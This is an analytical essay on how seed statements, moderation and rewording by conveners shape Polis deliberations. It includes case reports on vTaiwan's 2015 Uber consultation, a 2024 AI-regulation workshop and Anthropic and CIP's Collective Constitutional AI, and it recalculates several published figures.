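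Before a national radio programme about the council, the organisers went further and temporarily marked the seeds as meta-statements. Under the priority formula, this gave each seed a weight of 49, about ten times that of a new statement without votes. It also excluded the seeds when calculating the groups while the change lasted. Paice and Rausch expected only a slight effect on the clustering, but don't report a comparison with and without the seeds.

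### Moderation as a second choice of agenda

Conveners continue to shape the list by deciding which participant statements others can see. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, 59 of the 115 with a known policy (51 per cent) used strict moderation. In the wider collection, the share was 37 per cent.

Participants submitted 37,366 statements in the 112 conversations whose outcomes Gelauff compares. Conveners approved 38 per cent of them, rejected 45 per cent and made no decision on 17 per cent. Fewer than half of the submitted statements received a vote from anyone other than their author.

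The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations where participants could get through nearly all the available statements, and 30 per cent in those with longer lists. The overall rate is much higher because moderators rejected a large proportion of the statements in some conversations with many submissions.

Some well-known conversations are heavily filtered. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reuses statements from Taiwan's Uber conversation and three Klimarat conversations. Keeping only the statements that Polis marks as included removes roughly half of each export. The excluded half contains off-topic and inappropriate statements, as well as some that nobody voted on, so not all of it is suppressed opinion.

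Rejecting a statement also discards the work participants have already done in voting on it. The data contain 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected. About 11 per cent were automatic votes by the people who submitted the statements, which leaves about 161,000 that people chose to cast. The median participant cast 32.5 votes, so this equals all the votes of nearly 5,000 typical participants.

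To see what kinds of statements conveners reject, Gelauff compared the 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from others with statements in the same conversations that had the same number of votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower. Most of the difference was in passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher, which could be due to chance.

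This result is consistent with conveners mainly removing confusing or irrelevant statements, as the moderation guidelines suggest. It gives no sign that they systematically removed opinions the majority opposed. But the test covers only about 7 per cent of the rejected statements, because the rest had too few votes. If a convener used strict moderation to keep out an unwelcome opinion from the start, there would be no votes on it for Gelauff to analyse.

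Even neutral moderation rules can favour the convener's view of the issue. The Computational Democracy Project advises that if "We need better traffic management" is already in the conversation, the moderator should reject "Traffic management has been really bad" as a duplicate. Yet someone could agree that traffic management has been bad but prefer building a railway to improving it. Because the rule keeps whichever wording came first, it favours the convener's opening seeds, which are usually there before participants write anything.

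*Polis Discussion*, nishio's notes on debates among Polis users, records the view that opposing statements are usually unnecessary, presumably because people can press "disagree". It also records the reply that both sides should be present, since a group is easier to understand through what it supports. The consensus score is another reason to include both, because a proposal that every group rejects shows up as common ground only when someone states the opposite.

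The same notes describe how moderation burdens organisers. nishio suggests asking 10 to 20 willing participants to vote on new statements first, and leaving out any statement whose pattern of votes adds little to those of existing statements. This would save work, but with so few voters, different statements could easily receive similar votes by chance. The early voters would also gain influence over what everyone else could discuss.

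### Rewording without telling the author

Conveners can't edit a statement. To correct a typo or clarify a proposal, they have to reject the original and submit the new wording as a seed. The export doesn't link the two, so Gelauff looked for similar texts. Of the seeds that conveners added during a conversation, 9.8 per cent were near-duplicates of participant statements written earlier. In a comparison with an equal number of participant statements written later, the figure was 0.2 per cent.

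The difference suggests that some conveners reword participants' ideas, although two people can write similar statements independently. Nearly all the matching seeds resembled only one earlier statement, so there is little sign that conveners merge several suggestions into one. Gelauff found at least one match in 26 of the 70 conversations tested.

A reworded statement starts with no votes, and people who have already left won't see it. Polis also attributes it to the convener. Some statements that Gelauff's analysis counts as seeds may therefore be participants' ideas in the convener's words, which could partly explain why later seeds are more popular than opening ones.

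Polis doesn't notify participants when a moderator rejects their statements, so they have no prompt to clarify or defend them. They may assume that others saw the idea and ignored it. The Computational Democracy Project recommends telling participants the moderation rules and publishing the full export afterwards, including rejected statements. Outsiders can then see what the convener left out, but not why or exactly when.

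### Short lists and open-ended conversations

Seeding and moderation together determine whether anyone can finish a conversation. Gelauff calls a conversation exhaustible if participants tend to vote on most of the statements available to them, and open-ended if new statements keep them from doing so.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
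| Share of available statements the median participant voted on | 93% | 15% |
| Median votes in the first session | 33 | 27 |
| Median length of the first session | 226 seconds | 226 seconds |

The name describes the outcome, whether or not the convener intended it. Some conveners choose a short list by approving few statements. They can also stop participants from submitting any, using a setting that the Computational Democracy Project's *Conversation Configuration* describes. But a convener who means to approve many statements may get a similar result by approving them slowly, because most people will have voted and left before the new ones appear.

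People in exhaustible conversations cast more votes in the same time. Gelauff suggests that participants who are close to the end may keep going to finish the list, and about a third of them do finish it. This is plausible because Polis displays the number of statements remaining. However, conveners weren't assigned short or long lists at random, and those with short lists may have recruited people who were more willing to vote. Across all conversations, though, a list that is 10 per cent longer goes with about 2 per cent more votes per participant.

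The Klimarat's conversations received 5,761 statements in total. Some participants complained about repetition, or said they had spent hours voting and still saw "100+" statements remaining. The organisers at first removed only duplicates and unsuitable statements, but switched to a stricter moderation policy because too many duplicates were getting through. People who voted both before and after the switch therefore voted on statements moderated under different rules.

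When the list of statements is short, most people see nearly all of it, so routing has little effect on which votes are missing, and the convener's selection of statements matters more. An open-ended list gives participants more opportunity to change the agenda, but routing determines which small part of it each person sees. A convener who approves more statements to reduce the influence of the seeds therefore gives more influence to the routing rule.

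Closing submissions early is one compromise. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* gives the example of a two-week conversation that accepts statements only in the first week, leaving time for people to vote on the latest ones. The Klimarat accepted statements for nine days and then allowed three more days for voting. But a deadline helps less if most people take part at the beginning. Participation in the Klimarat's conversations peaked around the launch, when they were on the front page of Austria's largest tabloid, and Aufstehen received 26 per cent of its votes in the first 24 hours.

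Paice and Rausch suggest that they could have offered only the council's seeds for the first few days and then invited the public to add statements. This would have given the council the feedback it wanted, but early visitors would have had to return to vote on new statements. Gelauff similarly proposes starting with a small set of statements and using a more reliable login, so that conveners can contact participants when there is more to vote on.

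## Case report: vTaiwan

The Uber consultation made Polis widely known, and people often cite it as evidence that software can find agreement in a bitter dispute. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalls that taxi drivers tolerated Uber while it charged more than they did. Then the company introduced UberX, whose private drivers had no professional licences or passenger insurance and undercut taxi fares. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry and demanded that the government declare the service illegal. vTaiwan's earlier method relied on all domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group, and Tang says it didn't work for Uber. The organisers instead opened a Polis conversation to the public.

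### The date of the vote

The conversation took place in the summer of 2015. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* lists 145 statements with submission times from 30 June to 9 August 2015. Official voting began on 15 July and lasted about a month. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* dates the public meeting that followed to 27 August, and the Computational Democracy Project places the consultation in August 2015.

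Gelauff dates the vote to 2018, citing *vTaiwan*, an account of the process by Hsiao and colleagues. That paper came out in 2018, so Gelauff probably mistook its publication year for the year of the vote.

Polis drew all statements with equal probability until January 2018, after the Uber consultation. The priority formula, which favors popular statements, therefore can't explain the consensus on Uber.

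### How many people voted, and on how much

Published turnout figures range from 1,737 people to more than 4,500. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, an average of 27 votes per participant, or 14 per cent of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* gives an average of 10.57 votes per participant on 197 statements, or about 5 per cent.

Both averages may come from the same votes. Dividing 47,539 by 10.57 gives about 4,500, which is close to the turnout of "more than 4,500" reported in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. If so, the lower average includes about 2,800 people who opened the conversation but never voted, and the usual figure of 5 per cent understates how much the voters contributed.

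Small and colleagues report that moderation also cut the list to 98 statements, so a person who cast 27 votes could have covered up to 28 per cent of them. The software removed people with fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants to place on the map. It still had to fill in most of their votes with averages.

The facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other stakeholders, and used Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and from different places. They stopped recruiting when they judged that enough people had taken part. Because the participants weren't a random sample of Taiwan's population, the percentages describe only the people who responded, and a different mix of taxi drivers and Uber customers could have produced different results.

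### Who wrote the first statements

In the prompt, the organisers asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. *UberX 自用車載客* reproduces, in Chinese, the instructions that appeared below it. Participants were to begin each statement with "I feel", put separate feelings in separate statements and avoid questions. The instructions also directed them to a "common opinions" tab, which showed what people with different positions agreed on. In a note, the organisers explained that the aim was to find the range of groups and the opinions they shared, not to count people.

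These instructions encouraged people to look for common ground, but none of them was to write statements that opponents could accept. The organisers influenced the list of statements much more directly, by writing and editing a large part of it.

The list in Moats and Tseng identifies each statement's author by number, with 0 for the moderator. On 30 June this account added ten statements in just over eight minutes. Three recorded facts about the voter: "I have used Uber app/service", "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver". The others were about policy, such as whether Uber should pay local tax, insure its drivers, mark its cars clearly and charge more at peak times. Moats and Tseng suggest that the organisers may have taken some of these opinions from earlier discussions.

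By the end of the first official day, the moderator had written 19 of the 22 statements. The last four arrived within 18 seconds on 15 July. They described Uber as risky, opaque and unfair to competitors, and proposed that it register as a transport business. None of the 19 praised Uber's service. Two days later, another account posted the first statements that did, writing that Uber was better than a taxi and preferable for people who weren't in a hurry.

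### What the moderator changed

Over the following weeks, the moderator added 27 more statements, most of which closely resembled participants' statements that the moderator had rejected. The list therefore contains many edits alongside the original text.

On 23 July, for instance, a participant wrote at length that Uber had a rating system, that taxi drivers who behaved badly could keep working, and that the writer would no longer take taxis. Less than four minutes later, the moderator added a version that turned the complaint into a proposal: "I think customers not just the government should be able to rate Taxi cars". A taxi driver would almost certainly have disagreed with the original but might have accepted the new version.

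Other edits probably made statements more divisive. One participant wanted the government to control the profiles of "all drivers", and the moderator changed this to "all Uber drivers". Moats and Tseng interpret this as a clarification, which is plausible because the same person had just written about Uber. But the original wording would have covered taxi drivers too, and votes on the narrower version don't show what people thought about including them.

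Several participants submitted long statements complaining that the government was failing to stop an illegal business. The moderator rejected these and added a short one saying that the government should try to suspend Uber and that citizens needn't express opinions on the matter. The new statement received the most disagree votes in the conversation. The rejected statements questioned the government's competence and trustworthiness, and we can't tell how people would have voted on them.

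The moderator rejected 65 of the 145 statements on the list and left 80 visible. Of those 80, the moderator wrote 17 by the opening day and 27 afterwards. Only 36, or 45 per cent, were in other people's words, although other people had submitted 99 statements in all. The full count includes about 50 more statements, which probably arrived after the official month and might change these shares a little.

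Small and colleagues explain that the moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already represented. Keeping the list short also gave each statement more votes. If every statement had been equally likely to be shown, each would have received about 45 per cent fewer votes with 145 statements than with 80. But the limit meant that whoever controlled one account decided which ideas were duplicates and how to word many of the rest.

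### From four groups to two

A data scientist at Polis recalculated the opinion groups for each day of the consultation. According to Moats and Tseng, there were four groups on 15 July, three on 16 July and two on 17 July, and still two at the end. The four early groups probably mean little, because fewer than 90 people had joined by the end of the first day and Moats and Tseng couldn't tell what distinguished most of the groups.

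The two later groups were clearer. Small and colleagues describe one as in favour of Uber and ride-sharing and the other as opposed. When this division first appeared, the numbering of participants had reached at most 336, compared with more than 2,500 by early August. The moderator had written 25 of the 29 statements available by then, not counting those the moderator later rejected, so the software first found the division in votes on statements that came almost entirely from the organisers.

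The seeds did not necessarily create this division. Taxi drivers had protested against Uber before the conversation began, so almost any reasonable set of statements about the company would probably have separated its supporters from its opponents. The division also persisted after hundreds more people had voted and participants had added dozens of statements. The seeds may have had more influence on which other disputes remained hidden, such as those between city and rural passengers, because the early list had no statements about them.

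Moats and Tseng also suggest that showing participants two groups may have encouraged them to take sides. From 21 July, participants submitted many statements praising Uber's prices, safety and cars, followed by criticisms and then more praise. The division into two groups appeared shortly before these statements. However, the groups were recalculated afterwards, and participants may have seen a different number of groups at the time. Moats and Tseng accept that nobody can tell from the data whether the display changed what people wrote or the software detected polarisation that was already under way.

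They also argue that the groups were less distinct than the labels suggest. In their network, which links participants to the statements they agreed with, many people in the "anti-Uber" group were linked to statements about cheap fares and flexible work, while supporters of Uber wanted insurance and regulation. But the network leaves out disagree votes, which Polis uses. They concede that this could make the groups look more alike than they were, since people may have been divided mainly by what they rejected.

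### Did the algorithm find the agreement?

MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* gives the popular explanation of how Polis produces consensus. People see the divisions on the map and "naturally try to draft comments that will win votes from both sides", which gradually closes the gaps. In the same article, Tang says the map and the lack of a reply button stop people from wasting time on divisive statements.

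The best example comes from *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, an account of the consultation in translated extracts. A participant named Irvin Chen wanted the government to use the challenge from Uber to improve the management and quality of taxis, so that drivers and riders would get the same quality of service. His statement had 95 per cent support across all groups.

The closest match on Moats and Tseng's list dates from 26 July, after the two groups had appeared. The day before, its author had written that Uber was better and safer than taxis, and the moderator had rejected that statement. The same person then proposed improving taxis, and the moderator left the wording unchanged. The popular explanation predicts this kind of shift. But this is a single case, and the data don't show whether the author was responding to the map, to other statements or to the disappearance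 of the first statement.

The other broadly supported opinions had varied origins. The table compares those reported by Small and colleagues with the closest visible statements on the list. The matches are approximate because they are based on comparing the meaning of two separate English translations.

| Opinion with broad support | Author of the closest statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers should have insurance | Moderator, as a seed | 30 June |
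| Safety comes first | Participant | 18 July |
| Ride-sharing can reduce waste | Participant | 21 July |
| Ride-sharing offers flexible work | Same participant | 21 July |
| The quality of taxi service is uneven | Participant | 21 July |
| Regulation should be fair to all providers | Moderator, two hours after a similar participant statement | 21 July |
| Taxis should improve to match Uber | Participant | 26 July |

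Participants contributed most of these opinions, which supports Small and colleagues' claim that a fixed questionnaire could have missed much of the result. But their main example of agreement between the two sides is insurance, which the organisers had put on the agenda two weeks before the official opening.

A simple ranking by agreement would also have put the most popular statement at or near the top, without any clustering. If 95 per cent of all voters agree with a statement, then even if all the dissenters belonged to a group with only 30 per cent of the voters, 83 per cent of that group would still agree. The groups help more with statements that have, say, 70 per cent support, because that support could come from both sides or almost entirely from one.

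Divisive statements also showed little sign of dying out. On 29 July a participant wrote that Uber drivers were careful while taxi drivers drove too fast, and another wrote that taking a taxi was risky. Both statements stayed on the list. Others submitted "I think Uber provides a convenient and high quality service" four times in five minutes, and the moderator rejected all four. The visible list would have made the discussion seem less repetitive and partisan than the submissions were.

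The wording of statements also affected whether people agreed. According to Small and colleagues, opponents of Uber tended to disagree that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve. The two groups disagreed on whether Uber was sufficiently regulated but agreed that regulation should be fair. A moderator who reworded statements could therefore change whether a subject appeared in the report as a division or as common ground. A neutral principle like "fair regulation" may win support from people who want opposite rules, because taxi drivers and Uber drivers can each believe that fairness favours them.

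The software collected votes on far more opinions than a meeting could have discussed, and showed participants which ones both groups shared. It may also have encouraged them to write more conciliatory statements. But nobody ran the consultation without the map or measured opinions beforehand, so the agreement on insurance and better taxis could have existed before the consultation, and the taxi protests and arguments over legality could have drawn attention away from it.

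### What the government did with the results

The organisers had told participants that they would ask the transport ministry to respond, and would then decide whether to open another stage. The agreed points helped set the agenda for the meeting on 27 August, which Shareable says was streamed live. According to Moats and Tseng, the consensus entered the legislative process and the ministry revised several clauses in the relevant laws.

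Tang says the Multi-Purpose Taxi Act later turned Uber into a legal taxi company. In Tang's account, Uber operates as a registered fleet that doesn't undercut metered taxi fares. Taxis no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high, and rural co-operatives can use the same law to offer rides through an app.

Some of this resembles what participants discussed. The moderator's seeds had included peak pricing and the rule that taxis be yellow, although the seed on colour favoured keeping the rule. But none of the 80 visible statements proposed a minimum fare or rural co-operatives. Those ideas must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the meeting or later negotiations. The ministry got a public list of points to answer from the Polis results, and other people worked out the details of the law.

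### Critics of the agenda, and the organisers' case

Moats and Tseng's main criticism is that the prompt was a yes-or-no question, which they argue makes two opposing groups likely from the start. They suggest "how should uber be regulated, if at all?" as an alternative, but admit that its results would be harder to turn into a policy recommendation. Small and colleagues themselves advise against narrow yes-or-no prompts. But participants went well beyond the question, discussing carpooling, taxi quality and self-driving cars.

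Another objection is that the votes don't show why people cast them. Some participants were disputing what the question was more than giving an opinion on it. One statement classed Uber as an information technology company, which would have placed it under different rules. A person might vote for such a statement because they agreed with it or because they thought the issue was important, but Polis treats both votes alike. Moats and Tseng would like the software to take the text of statements into account and perhaps to look for at least three groups, even when opinion seems to be polarising. Looking for more groups would avoid a simple contest between two camps, but it could also divide people who don't really differ.

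The organisers defend their design by arguing that it gives participants more power over the agenda than a survey would. Small and colleagues say that Polis is meant to move this power away from those who run a conversation. Tang says the display was meant to show people where their friends and family stood in a debate that had become ideological. Replies were prevented to keep people from dragging the discussion off topic.

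Participants gained some power, since a conventional survey would not have included the 36 statements they wrote, among them the most popular one. But the organisers still chose the question, wrote most of the early statements, decided which submissions others could see and took the results to the ministry. Small and colleagues consider training for moderators and facilitators vital, partly to keep such choices unbiased.

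### From divisive statements to a workshop

In 2015 the points of agreement helped set the agenda for the public meeting, but in 2024 vTaiwan did the opposite. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a consultation on how Taiwan should regulate artificial intelligence. vTaiwan ran it with the Taiwan Network Information Center to gather input for a proposed basic law. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted on Polis. Three days later, 44 people, only some of whom had voted online, came to a workshop in Taipei.

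Polis reported five opinion groups. The organisers drew a decision tree from these groups and the statements that separated them, and ChatGPT summarised what each group seemed to believe. The workshop then took up the five statements that had most divided the online voters. Yang and Bachmann give no formula for this ranking. The 104 voters averaged about 21 per group, and not all of them would have voted on every statement, so a few votes could have decided which statements made the top five.

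At the workshop, participants rated each statement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A moderator invited people with different views to explain their reasons, and everyone then voted again. Yang and Bachmann call the method ReadTheRoom, and report these changes, among others:

| Statement | Reported change |
|---|---|
| AI companies should disclose algorithms and data | 53.1% changed their vote; average moved from −0.03 to −0.34 |
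| The market should solve AI's impact on industry | 30.0% changed their vote |
| Governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes | Average moved from −0.17 to 0.69 |

At most 44 people voted, so 53.1 per cent can only mean 17 out of 32. The percentages represent small numbers of people, and the five results come from the same group on a single day.

Yang and Bachmann also conclude that discussion reduced polarisation, but they define their index in two ways. One is the standard deviation of the votes (a measure of how spread out they are) divided by the range of the scale. That can't exceed about 0.5, yet they report values of 0.75 for disclosure and 0.95 for the market. These values fit the other definition, the standard deviation after the discussion divided by the one before, so the spread of votes fell by 25 per cent on disclosure and by only 5 per cent on the market.

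A narrower spread of opinions doesn't necessarily mean agreement on a policy. On disclosure, people's opinions moved closer together, but the average only shifted from neutral to slightly negative, so the group didn't clearly support or reject the idea.

The study had no comparison group that voted twice without a discussion, so it can't separate the effect of hearing other people's reasons from the effect of being asked again. Yang and Bachmann warn that the live display of results may have drawn people towards the prevailing opinion, and suggest secret voting as a remedy. Participants agreed that the discussion had helped them learn new perspectives (an average of 1.60 on the same scale), though people who choose to attend a workshop may be unusually open to other views.

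Yang and Bachmann defend the focus on disagreement by arguing that ordinary deliberations waste time repeating what everyone already accepts. Focusing on disagreement is a reasonable use of an evening, but it sets the agenda just as the 2015 rule did. An issue on which all five groups agreed got none of the discussion time reserved for the five statements, even if the government intended to do the opposite of what they had agreed. In 2015, taking forward only the points of agreement would have left out whether Uber should be allowed to operate at all, the issue the taxi drivers had come to protest about.

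Selecting divisive statements also affects the measured results, because votes that start far apart have more room to converge than votes that are already close together. The workshop's results are therefore weak evidence of how discussion would affect a typical statement from the same conversation. Some participants also objected to the definitions and wording of the five statements, but had to vote on the same text before and after the discussion. Yang and Bachmann propose having AI update the statements as people talk. This would make the statements more relevant to the discussion, but comparing the two votes would no longer measure a change of opinion on the same question.

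## Case report: Collective Constitutional AI

In Taiwan, officials and stakeholders discussed the results of a Polis conversation before anyone changed the law. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI development, used Polis results more directly. They asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow, then trained a language model on the statements with the highest group-aware consensus. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise and lists every seed statement and final principle, so readers can follow a seed from the conveners' draft to the model's behaviour.

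The training method, Constitutional AI, starts with a list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices then guide the chatbot's training. Anthropic's employees had already written a 58-principle constitution for the company's Claude models. Huang and colleagues call it the Standard constitution and the one based on the Polis votes the Public constitution.

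### Pilots, screening and the 30-vote rule

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because it had no data on race. The team admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it. The sample is therefore more representative of Americans who follow AI than of Americans in general.

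The team first ran pilots without seed statements. Participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. Clear examples helped them write useful ones. This is the main evidence that the seeds were needed, but the team did not publish how many people took part in the pilots or how many of their statements were unusable.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post that preceded the paper, also attributes confusion in the pilots to a lack of screening. One unscreened participant submitted a rambling sentence about having a chance at the top and going on holiday. If some pilots lacked both seeds and screening, the improvement could have come from either.

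For the main exercise, the team modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer were available, before they could write their own. According to Huang and colleagues, this reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that people had to spend several minutes with other people's ideas before adding their own.

### The 21 seeds

The team wrote 21 seeds, close to the median of 23 in Gelauff's collection. Seven drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. To get a range of views, the team tagged possible seeds by type, for example as promoting good behaviour, avoiding bad behaviour or potentially controversial, and aimed for a roughly even spread. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice was "inherently subjective".

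The table gives each seed in shortened form and the number of the matching principle in the Public constitution. Six of the matched seeds appear word for word in the paper's list of statements that the team merged. The other three match a final principle almost exactly.

| The AI should… | Tag | Final principle |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | | 31 |
| Balance both sides of controversial political issues | | None |
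| Not say racist or sexist things | | 60 |
| Not be threatening or aggressive | From Anthropic | 20 |
| Not harm the user or anyone else | | 57 |
| Act on values of universal human equality | From Anthropic | 65 |
| Respect human rights, including fair treatment | From Anthropic | 40 |
| Not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | From Anthropic | 25 |
| Not seem to give official professional advice | | None |
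| Not act as if it has a human identity | | None |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | From Anthropic; controversial | None |
| Be obedient to the user | | None |
| Not threaten humanity | From Anthropic | 24 |
| Give information only when very confident of it | | 68 |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | From Anthropic; controversial | None |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | Controversial | None |
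| Rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Controversial | None |
| Protect free speech, even for offensive content | Controversial | None |
| Put the common good before individual rights | Controversial | None |
| Put individual liberty before collective welfare | Controversial | None |
| Support democracy | Controversial | None |

Nine of the 21 seeds reached the constitution, including five of the seven from Anthropic. None of the eight controversial seeds did. A few of the seeds that didn't reach it share a theme with one of its principles. The paper doesn't give the votes or scores of individual seeds, but the team published the data needed to calculate them.

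Failed seeds help explain what the Public constitution leaves out. Four of Anthropic's 58 principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The Public constitution has no equivalent, but participants had the chance to support one because the team seeded a statement on the subject. The Public constitution also has no close match for Anthropic's principle about responses being suitable for children. No seed raised that subject, so participants may have rejected the idea, or nobody may have proposed it.

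### From 1,127 statements to 275

Moderators kept 275 of the conversation's 1,127 statements, or 24 per cent, compared with the 38 per cent that conveners approved across Gelauff's collection. The 275 probably include the seeds, because the paper's list of merged "public statements" contains some of them. If so, participants wrote roughly 254 of the 275, and the seeds made up less than 8 per cent.

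Anthropic and Huang et al. both report an average of 34 votes per participant, but dividing 38,252 votes by 1,002 participants gives about 38. An average that rounds to 34 would require between 1,109 and 1,141 participants.

The most likely explanation is that the vote total includes votes from people whom the team later removed as invalid. Huang and colleagues' figure shows two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people, or 1,094 in all, and Anthropic notes that its version of the figure uses data from before the clean-up. Polis also leaves most people with fewer than seven votes out of the groups, so the original total could easily have exceeded 1,109 people. Someone may instead have divided the votes by the 1,127 statements rather than by the number of participants, which also gives 34. If the first explanation is correct, the 1,002 people in the final sample may have cast fewer than 38 votes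 each on average.

CIP moderated the conversation alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. It removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant and badly worded statements. Where possible, it rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For instance, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which later became a principle.

CIP also removed statements it considered technically infeasible or about a product's capabilities rather than its values, such as "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should be up to date with all current events". Huang and colleagues explain that the model couldn't report crimes, and that keeping it up to date would require more than a new constitution.

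The reasoning works better for the second statement than for the first. Up-to-date information is mostly an engineering problem, but people can disagree about whether an AI system should report its users to the police. Votes on that question would have recorded a public view even if the model couldn't act on it. By excluding the statement, the moderator used one model's limits to determine which values people could discuss.

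The rule also left in some statements about capabilities, so the final constitution includes principles favoring responses that are "as smart as possible" and responses that show learning from mistakes. When the team asked the model trained on this constitution whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered that its knowledge didn't change with new experiences, which is more accurate for a model that has finished training.

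### Ninety-five ideas and a cut-off of 0.723

Polis' method divided the participants into two groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

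Huang and colleagues chose this number mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail, since they knew the method worked with a constitution of that length. They acknowledge that there was no true reference point. The length of a company document thus determined how much agreement a public statement needed, and a longer document would have let in less popular statements. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85 per cent agreement in each to meet the cut-off, because 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723.

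By my count from the paper's appendix—

which lists 72 statements that the team condensed into 34, and leaves 41 principles that each came from a single statement—about 113 statements passed. That is 41 per cent of the 275, and the seeds' success rate, nine out of 21, is 43 per cent. As a set, the seeds did about as well as other statements, but only because all the controversial ones failed. Of the other 13, nine passed.

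Because only agreement raises a statement's score, the constitution also leaves out statements that both groups rejected. One may be "AI should have emotion", which Huang and colleagues list among those with low overall agreement.

### Merging duplicates

Three people independently merged similar statements by hand and settled their differences by consensus. Anthropic links this step to routing, since Polis shows each person only some of the statements and people may submit an idea without knowing that someone else already has. The number of versions of an idea therefore depends partly on which statements Polis showed people, and isn't a reliable measure of how many people care about it.

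The team gave every principle the same weight in training, so an idea counted for more if it appeared in several versions. Ten of the statements that passed were about objectivity and bias, and would have made up about 9 per cent of the constitution if kept separate. The team condensed them into four principles, or 5 per cent. "Choose the response that is least scary", which came from a single idea, has the same weight as each of those four. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and isn't sure it made the right choice.

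Merging also kept much of the seeds' wording. The team combined a participant's statement that AI should help the human "as much as they possibly can" with the seed about being as helpful as possible, and used the seed's words in the merged version. The principle on racism and sexism combines the seed with two other statements, one about not encouraging racism and one about discrimination.

### Did the seeds make a difference?

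Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that the seeds made "a material difference in the final output". Their reasons are that 275 statements remained after moderation and that only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. They didn't test this by repeating the exercise with other seeds or by recalculating the results without the original ones.

The claim seems to conflict with the pilots. The team added seeds because people wrote different, less useful statements without them, so the seeds were meant to change what people submitted. The claim could still be true if the seeds taught participants the format and scope of a good statement without changing which values they proposed. But the seeds also express values, and the pilots can't separate the two effects.

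The 30-vote rule made the seeds harder to avoid. The first authors had to vote on all 21 before they could write, and later authors saw fewer as the list grew. If Polis had drawn every statement with equal probability, an author's first 30 votes would have included about 13 seeds when the list had 50 statements, six when it had 100 and two when it had 275. Even then, about 92 per cent of authors would have voted on at least one seed before writing. The weighted draw Polis used in 2023 would change these figures, probably reducing them for seeds that already had many votes. But later authors also read statements by early authors, who had read the seeds before writing.

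Seeds also had the most time to collect votes. Suppose the list grew steadily from 21 to 275 statements, each of the 1,002 participants cast 38 votes, and every statement had an equal chance. Then

expected votes on a seed = sum over participants of min(1, 38 / statements available)

This gives about 360 votes for a seed and 90 for a statement added halfway through. The seeds would receive about 20 per cent of all votes despite making up less than 8 per cent of the list. About the first 200 participants, more than a "few", would each see at least half of the seeds.

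Extra votes help only statements close to the cut-off of 0.723. Suppose 86 per cent of each group agrees with a statement. With Polis' usual adjustment for small numbers of votes, it would score about 0.73 as a seed with 360 votes, enough to reach the constitution, but only about 0.71 as a later addition with 90 votes. About 24 statements scored between the median of 0.70 and the cut-off, so small differences like this could have affected several of them.

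The seeds could also have influenced the result through the opinion groups, since the controversial ones were well suited to dividing people. But the high cut-off limits this effect. If the two groups, of 708 and 386 people, vote at similar rates, a statement with more than about 90 per cent agreement overall passes even if everyone who doesn't agree is in the smaller group, and one with less than 82 per cent fails however its support is divided. The grouping affects whether a statement passes only between those figures, although different seeds might have produced groups of other sizes, or more than two groups.

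Nine of the 75 principles, or 12 per cent, contain the substance of a seed and usually its wording. For five of the nine, the team merged the seed with a similar statement that had also passed, so the idea would probably have survived without the seed. The paper lists no similar statement for the other four, which concern aggression, human rights, torture and confidence in information, so they might not have appeared without the seeds. But participants may have submitted similar statements that CIP rejected as duplicates of the seeds.

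Huang and colleagues released the anonymised input and the code they used to create the constitution, which would allow better tests. An analyst could delete the 21 seeds, recalculate the groups and see which participant statements cross the cut-off. Another test would compare participants who had voted on a particular seed before writing a statement with those who hadn't. Since Polis draws statements partly at random, it would be good evidence of the seed's influence if those who had voted on it were more likely to write about its subject. The analysis would need to account for the changing odds of seeing each seed.

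### Seeds presented as public opinion

Several of the examples the team used to illustrate the public's views were its own seeds. Anthropic's post and the paper both quote two "conflicting public statements" that failed because the groups disagreed. One puts the common good before individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty before collective welfare. The groups did respond to them differently, but both statements were seeds, so the team had chosen the dispute and written both sides of it.

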